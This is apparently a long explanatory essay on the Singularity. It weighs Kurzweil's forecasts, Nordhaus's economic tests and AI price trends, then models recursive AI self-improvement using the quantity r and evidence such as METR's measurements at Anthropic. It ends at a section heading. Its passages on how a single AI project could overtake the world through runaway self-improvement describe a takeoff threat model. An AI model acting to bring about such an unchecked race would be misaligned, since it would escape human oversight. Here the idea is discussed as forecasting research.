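Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers comes from his chart of milestones in the history of life and technology. He took the data from two articles by Modis, who considers the data too weak to support Kurzweil's argument. Kurzweil describes fifteen independent lists, but one was the average of thirteen others, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. The Nobel Prize winner Paul Boyer had supplied a list without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Specialists had also concentrated on the periods they studied, which gave some stretches of history too much weight.

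Recent events may also seem more important than they are, so lists of milestones become more crowded toward the present. Suppose a historian picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years. Plotted on logarithmic axes, as on Kurzweil's chart, these gaps form a straight line. A historian who followed the same rule in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line and could have concluded that a singularity was near.

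*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* notes that Kurzweil's milestones lie along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. The historian's events also lie along a hyperbola, which always reaches infinity on the date the historian made the list. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since people used stone tools for more than two million years with few changes. But we cannot tell from the chart how much is real and how much comes from the way people remember history.

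Modis later tried to test the milestones against new events in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He reports that an exponential trend implied further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His logistic trend puts the next one at about 2033. The test depends on what counts as a milestone, since someone who included the smartphone or the neural networks that transformed AI in the 2010s could find an event close to each date.

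The American physicist Jonathan Huebner used a different measure and found that innovation was slowing. In 2005 he took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873. Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and did not measure innovation.

Even if the list is sound, the result depends on dividing by population. The world has about six times as many people as it did in 1873, so even if each person were half as inventive, humanity would produce three times as many innovations a year. The count also gives the transistor the same weight as a minor device, though Kurzweil's theory treats it as a new paradigm, which matters far more than a typical invention.

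### Economists' tests

Cheaper computing changes the economy only if people find enough uses for it. John Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005) sums up Kurzweil's claim as acceleration toward an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human. For an economist, much depends on demand. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on it, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less. In that case, the faster the price falls, the less further improvements matter to the economy.

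Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned this idea into a set of tests. He defined the Singularity as the time when economic growth exceeds 20 percent a year. In his model, people produce goods with labor and with "information capital", such as computers and software. The growth rate of output is:

g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × n

In this equation, g(A) is the rate at which information capital becomes more productive, g(K) is the rate at which its quantity grows, and n is the growth rate of labor. The share α measures how much output depends on information capital. If computing improves by 50 percent a year, the improvement adds one percentage point to growth when α is 0.02 and 40 points when α is 0.8.

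Whether α rises depends on how easily information can replace labor and other inputs. If firms readily substitute information for these inputs as it gets cheaper (an "elasticity of substitution" above 1), α approaches 1, the economy consists mostly of information capital producing more information capital, and growth speeds up without limit. If they can't, scarce labor holds growth back however good the computers are. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improved by 10 percent a year, and growth accelerated sharply after about 70 years.

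He first checked consumer demand, using American data on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending on information technology was an exception, since its share rose as its prices fell. He then applied six tests to production:

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found in American data |
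|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily | Unclear, with an elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, about half a percentage point more each year since 2000 |
| The amount of capital per unit of output rises faster and faster | No, it fell slowly after 1960 |
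| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it would not dominate within a century |
| Official statistics hide rapid productivity growth | No |

In the simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital received about 80 percent of income. Nordhaus extended the recent trend and found that the United States would not reach that share until about 2100. He concluded that the Singularity was not near. The final version of the paper appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021.

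The tests are good evidence that computers had not begun to transform the economy by about 2015. They are weaker evidence about 2045, because Nordhaus extended the trends at a steady rate, although his own model predicts they would speed up. He calls such projections "primitive". His data also predate AI systems that can write software or hold a conversation, so they cannot show how easily such systems replace labor. The tests could also miss a human-level machine for years, until businesses had reorganized their work around it.

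### The price of computing and the price of AI

The price of computing has kept falling exponentially, but more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book in The Spectator, writes that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion by 2024. That is a 4,000-fold improvement, or one doubling about every nineteen months. Kurzweil's own figure is higher, at 11,200-fold, but yearly doubling would have produced far more than either.

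At 48 billion computations per second per dollar, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³ computations per second. The formula that Kurzweil fitted in 2005 gives 10¹⁶ for 2023, about 200 times as much. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, as he now estimates, reaching 10¹⁶ will take about ten years.

The shortfall matters more for the 2045 forecast, because Kurzweil based that date on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations a second. Reaching that from the 2024 level would take about 41 more doublings, which would take until the late 2070s at sixteen months each. Each tenfold increase in spending on computers would bring the date forward by only about four and a half years. His 2024 book keeps the 2045 date even though the trend behind it has slowed.

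The price of AI has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by a factor of 13 a year. A $50,000 car whose price fell that fast would cost $296 after two years.

One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, has multiple-choice questions on physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in January 2025 it cost OpenAI's model o3 about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question.

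Roodman and Bye estimate that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing, four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. These ratios compare exponential rates, so computing becomes about 1.5 times cheaper a year (13^(1/6) ≈ 1.5). At that rate, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every nineteen or twenty months, which is close to the rate in Honigmann's figures. Better algorithms and smaller models account for much of the rest of the fall in AI's price.

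Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. Another study found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026, full report) measures the trend only from 2023, and three years of data are too few to tell an exponential from an S-curve.

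Demand has so far grown more than fast enough to offset falling prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nordhaus's model requires this kind of growth for acceleration, but the scale is small, since that quarterly rate comes to about $40 billion a year, little more than 0.1% of the American economy. Much of the money also pays for training better models, so the total does not show how many more answers people buy when the price of each one falls.

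### How Kurzweil and others scored his forecasts

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of forecasts for 2009 and 2019. In his own review of the forecasts for 2009, Kurzweil counted 147 and rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the forecast to come true within a year or two. He combined the entirely and essentially correct forecasts to get a success rate of 86 percent.

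Some of Kurzweil's ratings are generous. He rated as correct his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. His evidence included music players clipped to shirts and a jacket with many pockets for gadgets. To support his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, he counted a printer on a desk and suggested counting each processor core as a separate computer.

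Stuart Armstrong (2013) organized an independent check of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, described in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the forecasts into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated them much more harshly. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. He told them to ignore the effects of the Covid pandemic.

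| Who scored the forecasts | Year forecast | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% (correct or "essentially correct") | 2% (another 12% partly correct) | None |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

The raters did not always agree, and vague wording explains part of the gap. A Kurzweil sympathizer can read "common" as "on sale somewhere", while a skeptic may expect to see it everywhere. Commenters on the 2013 results pointed out that some predictions depend on others, so one mistake can make several fail. But these problems are unlikely to account for a difference between 86 percent and 42 percent.

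Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Many of the predictions were specific, so random guesses would have been right much less than 30 percent of the time. Others were easy, and nobody has a good way to measure how easy. Raters found his prediction that there would still be a human underclass in 2019 the most accurate of those for that year.

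### Computing compared with biology and nanotechnology

Kurzweil's clearest successes are in computing and communications:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Computing** | |
| A computer will beat the world chess champion by 1998 | Deep Blue did so in 1997 |
| A worldwide network will link people and knowledge in the 1990s | The World Wide Web did this |
| People will commonly use translating telephones by 2009 | The first popular apps appeared that year |
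| A supercomputer will perform 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009 | IBM's Sequoia reached about this speed in 2012 |
| Self-driving cars will be in use by 2009 | Driverless taxis opened to the public about a decade later |
| A $4,000 computer will match the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, by 2019 | An expensive desktop computer was more than 1,000 times slower |
| Virtual reality will include a fully convincing sense of touch by 2019 | It did not |
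| **Biology and nanotechnology** | |
| Circuits made of carbon nanotubes will be widespread by 2019 | Nearly all chips were still silicon |
| Medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy every year from about 2011 | American life expectancy rose by a few months in total from 2011 to 2024 |
| Genetics will overcome most major diseases in the 2010s | Heart disease and cancer remained the leading causes of death |

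Kurzweil admits some of these misses. When an interviewer for Fortune (2017) asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars. Even in computing, he predicted software's abilities better than he predicted hardware. One commenter on Armstrong's results noted that Kurzweil's forecast of widespread neural networks, which many experts would have dismissed in 1999, had come true by 2019.

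Kurzweil's errors in biology stem from his argument that medicine became an information technology once scientists could read the genome, and should therefore improve exponentially. The cost of sequencing DNA did fall exponentially, but a new drug also needs trials in patients, which take years because diseases and side effects take years to develop. Nordhaus's question about substitution applies here too, because cheap information speeds up medicine only as far as it can replace slow experiments.

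### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake was $20,000 in total, with the winnings going to a charity of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours interviewing a computer and each of three people by text. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

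The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran an easier test at the University of California, San Diego, and published the results in 2025. Each participant held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, then said which was the person. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of character, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 percent of the time.

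GPT-4.5 passed this version of the test four years before Kurzweil's date. The result does not settle the bet, because a judge with two hours instead of five minutes can ask many more questions and has more chances to notice a contradiction. The effect of the character also suggests that style matters a lot in a short conversation. Winning the bet would not show that a machine could do all the intellectual work people do, since a model can chat convincingly and still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

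In a film Kurzweil made about the Singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He agrees that Kapor would win the money in that case, but says his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expect machines to take centuries to pass, if they ever do. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks machines will never pass, but it is less convincing as a defense of his method, which he recommends for its precise timing.

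### Kurzweil's current forecasts

Kurzweil has not changed his main dates. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, Sarosiek (2025) complains that the book does not satisfactorily explain why earlier predictions failed.

In *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, Gefen (2026) reports that Kurzweil now expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" in about 2032. Medicine would then add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes, though people would still die of accidents and infections. Kurzweil expects AI to make this possible by screening millions of possible treatments and simulating their effects. Gefen notes that most of the relevant research is still limited to cell studies, animal trials or early tests in people, and often aims at particular diseases of old age instead of aging itself.

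Kurzweil has repeatedly pushed this date back. In 2001 he expected medicine to pass the threshold by 2011. His 2024 book says that "diligent people" will reach it by around 2030, and in 2026 he named 2032, 21 years later than his 2001 forecast.

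## Would AI that improves AI run away?

Good expected an intelligence explosion once a machine could design machines better than people can, but he did not estimate how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving AI, so researchers have begun to measure the size of the improvements and the time they take.

### Good's argument in five steps

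Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers added an assumption that the argument needs. He used "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. To get from AI+ to AI++, he assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. The argument then runs:

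1. People will build a machine that is better than any human at designing AI. Critics who think software can never match a human mind reject this.
2. Intelligence is an ability that can keep rising far above the human level. Kevin Kelly and François Chollet reject this.
3. A machine that is more intelligent than its designers by some proportion can design a successor that exceeds it by at least the same proportion. David Thorstad rejects this.
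4. Nothing outside the designer's mind, such as a shortage of computers or the time experiments take, stops the process. Chollet and Thorstad reject this too.
5. Machines will therefore become far more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky adds that a single project could go through the whole process before anyone else caught up, which Robin Hanson denies.

To see why Chalmers's assumption matters, suppose the first machine is 10 percent better than its human designers. If every later machine also gains 10 percent, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as good as people. But if the gains halve each time (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than people. In both cases each machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but only the first case is an explosion.

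### Kelly on the many kinds of intelligence

The phrase "10 percent better" treats intelligence as a single quantity. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against this in his 2017 article *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He thinks a mind is a mixture of separate abilities. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly therefore considers "smarter than humans" meaningless, and expects machines that are better than people at some things and worse at others.

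Good's argument requires growth in only one of these abilities, skill at designing AI. A machine could be bad at finding acorns and still start the process. Kelly's objection is stronger against Good's conclusion because, as Chalmers also noted, skill at AI research may not bring other abilities with it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present a mathematical model that separates the "narrow" abilities that help improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that the rest of the economy needs. In their model, algorithms can improve faster and faster while economic growth does not speed up. They think this could happen if AI mainly improves at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer.

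Kelly also criticizes what he calls "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argues that nobody could cure aging just by thinking about the existing data, because the necessary experiments on cells and people take time.

### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

Chollet, an AI researcher who was then at Google, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*:

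1. Intelligence is always skill at particular problems, in a particular body and environment. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long.
2. Much of what people can do comes from civilization, including its language, books and tools. People with very high IQs rarely achieve far more than everyone else.
3. A better brain would therefore gain little without a better environment.
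4. Civilization as a whole does improve itself, but it has not exploded.

Chollet's main example is science. Discoveries lead to better instruments, more wealth and more scientists, which in turn lead to more discoveries. Yet he judges that scientific progress has been roughly steady, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Later discoveries are harder to make, and scientists in a larger community spend more of their time keeping up with each other's results.

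Yudkowsky published a reply that December on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He argued that the brain must matter a great deal, because a chimpanzee raised among people has the same civilization around it but never learns physics. Human brains evolved without any practice at building rockets, he added, yet people reached the Moon. He also repeated his point that human brains have done all the research so far, so the history of science cannot show what happens when the researchers' minds improve too.

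Yudkowsky's last point limits what anyone can conclude from the history of science, but it does not show that better minds would overcome the growing difficulty. Chollet's point about the environment is also weaker now, because language models learn from a large part of what civilization has written down. But these models still depend on computers, data and experiments that they cannot produce by thinking alone.

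### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that a small team might find a few key insights and build a self-improving AI that would overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He compared this to human evolution. A human brain is just three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, but only humans have cities and science.

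Hanson based his forecast on economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in industrial societies. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to weeks or months, and Hanson thought machine intelligence could cause one. So he too expected something like a Singularity, but one that the whole world economy would go through together.

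His reason was that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which other people copy, buy or build on. No single team makes enough of them to leave everyone else behind. Hanson thought the same was true of minds, and that they owe their power mostly to a huge stock of knowledge. He wrote a post praising Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

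In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that success at one game is weak evidence that a single advance could improve a system at everything.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were both partly right about language models. As Yudkowsky expected, these models use a fairly simple general method instead of facts entered by hand. But they needed an enormous amount of human knowledge to learn from, and rival companies have built models of similar ability, as Hanson's view predicts. This evidence doesn't settle what will happen once AI does most of the AI research.

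### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* in 2024. He argues that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite:

- Good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as much research in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.
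- The slowest part of a process can hold back the rest, however much the other parts improve.
- Physics limits how small and efficient a computer can be.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady, linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

Whether the chess example shows linear or exponential improvement depends on the scale. In the Elo system that rates chess players, a player with a 400-point rating lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score about a hundred. If a program's rating rises linearly, by the same amount every year, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially.

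The chip example shows that progress can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find. Research increased 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of research therefore brought about five doublings of density. If better chips had increased the amount of research in proportion to their density, progress would have sped up enormously. Thorstad is right that later improvements take more research, but the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the effort each improvement requires.

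### The quantity r

Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, use r for the number of times software performance doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), doubling the input has to more than double the output for progress to accelerate.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to the level of the software. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

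1. To double software performance, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, but research is twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total. If r is 1, the work and the research speed both double, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

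| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 64 years | about 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 39 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.6 months | 2.5 years |

This is the same mathematics as in the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, where knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W^a. Here a equals 2 − 1/r, so a is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

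The value of r also affects the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another and neither copies the other. If r is 1, the leader's software is always about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If r is 2, the lead starts at about the same size but grows. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the rival is only finishing its fifth, so the leader's software is 32 times as good.

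No real process would reach infinity after 41 months. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient, or roughly 40 doublings, before it reached physical limits. Training a leading new model also takes about three months. When r is 2, the fifth doubling takes only three months, so progress could not keep accelerating on that schedule unless AI shortened training or found improvements that did not require it.

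### Estimates of r

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Forethought cites a range of 0.8 to 3.5 from Epoch AI, which studied efficiency gains in several areas of software. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted such figures to cover other kinds of progress and to count only the thinking that goes into research. Their estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the table above, ten doublings take two and a half years if r is 3.6 and 18,000 years if it is 0.4. Forethought puts the chance that software progress would accelerate on its own at about 50 percent.

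Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for r. In their data, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs (staff, computers for experiments and AI) also roughly tripled. When both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates, so it is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They also list estimates that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, which would make r about 1.1, or tenfold, which would make it 2.1. But companies have begun to use far more AI in their research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are more than tripling each year, r is lower.

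All these estimates come from years when people did most of the research. They also treat r as constant, although it would probably fall as software approached its limits.

### How strong the whole loop is

The calculation with r assumes that doubling software performance doubles research effort, which is not yet true because people still do much of the work. Let m be the number of times research effort doubles when software performance doubles. Each doubling of software performance then takes 2^(1/r − m) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r × m is greater than 1.

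Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that if r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if a one-point rise in the score makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a figure of about 9 percent, which makes m roughly 0.6, so the loop would speed up research but not run away. The same is true if r is 1.1, but at 2.1 the loop would run away. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and note that the 9 percent figure has been rising.

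They also write that fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion, though Good thought it would. Automation can raise m to 1, but progress would still slow down if r were below 1.

### Whether scarce computers block the loop

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of its products. Most of the rest went to experiments. If the number of computers stays fixed, researchers who think ten times as fast may spend most of their time waiting for results.

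How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time on thought and half on experiments, and neither can replace the other. Thinking ten times as fast makes the project only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thought would only double its speed. Economists often use a different formula, in which output is proportional to the square root of thought times the square root of computing. Under that formula, ten times as much thought makes research 3.2 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast, and there is no upper limit.

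In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing to test which description fits AI companies better. Their results were inconclusive. In one version of their analysis, researchers could readily replace computing, but in another, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they could hardly replace it at all. That assumption would be right if the benefits of the best ideas appear only at full scale, much as the advantage of Transformers grew with compute. Each useful experiment would then need more computing as the largest models grow.

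Davidson argues that better AI researchers would make more progress with the same computers. They could choose more informative experiments, test ideas on smaller models and stop failing runs early. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

A shortage of computers might only delay an acceleration. Forethought describes two more feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and robots build more chip factories. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent when software and chip design improve together, and at 90 percent when factories are included. But new factories take years to build, so an acceleration that depends on them would start slowly and look more like the worldwide growth Hanson predicted.

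### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

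METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the company's models improved between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had improved since then.

| Analysis | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

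METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

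A doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If better algorithms caused the whole speed-up, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast allowing for uncertainty.
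2. If thought and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in thought has to be the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The agreement is not very strong evidence, since people often misjudge their own productivity and the square in the second step is an assumption. Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts instead from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that, on standard economic assumptions and if the code is of the same quality, coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher can do, though some of his colleagues disagree.

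These measurements mostly concern m, and they show that better AI now adds a lot to AI research, but not that r is above 1. If research effort triples once and then grows at its old rate, progress also triples at first, then gradually returns to its earlier pace as ideas become harder to find. A one-year average could look the same during this temporary speedup as at the start of an explosion. The best evidence on r would be progress that kept speeding up while spending on staff and computers grew no faster than before.

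METR looked for signs of a slowdown and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts somewhat against a low value of r, but diminishing returns might take longer than a year to show.

### Measuring research judgment

If computing for experiments is scarce, it matters how well AI chooses which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The system being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same throughout, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They also recruited 24 human experts,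 at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

A model scores 2 if it reaches the human expert's result with half as much computation. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best score doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months since then. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

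Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way. Measured by the quality of solutions after all 40 hours, the models improved steadily over the whole period, doubling every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' solutions for originality. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the tasks may not have required one. Long-term progress in AI might require new components, since adjusting known methods eventually stops producing gains.

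The tasks were easier than real research in some ways. Each had a clear measure of success that took minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. Each task also specified the problem, so the test did not measure whether the models can choose problems worth solving.

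Better judgment about experiments has the same effect as more computing, which supports Davidson's side of the dispute about bottlenecks. It raises m but isn't direct evidence about r. When Jaffe and Sherburn add the recent trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress in algorithms sustains itself under most of the plausible assumptions if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it does so only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

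### The disagreement over timing

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, disagree mainly about whether the software loop is strong enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked both how likely AI is to surpass every human expert within about three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent, and Erdil put it at 10 to 20 percent.

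Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot after that, and AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks this would require software to improve by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply of computers and data. He considers the evidence for this insufficient, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo's forecast requires r to stay above 1 through many doublings, while Erdil's allows the loop to fade early or stall until more computers are available.

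Patel (2026) recently moved toward Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well, because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method works without a theory of why. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

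Patel's comparison is good evidence that AI will take over more of the research, but weaker evidence about what happens after that, because a mathematician can check a proof with few resources, while a laboratory may need thousands of chips to check an idea about training.

AI companies could narrow the disagreement with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI. They also suggest an experiment in which a company gives its research teams random amounts of labor and computing. This would directly show how far labor and computing can replace each other, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labor instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the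 staff, twice the computing or both.

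## Is it a faith, and what became of the Singularitarians?

Some critics of the Singularity argue that the idea is a religious hope in technical language, and that people accept it because they want to escape death. These critics say little about growth curves or research budgets. The movement has changed a great deal since 2000. Yudkowsky, who wrote its *Principles*, now wants governments to stop the work he once wanted to speed up.

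### "The rapture for nerds"

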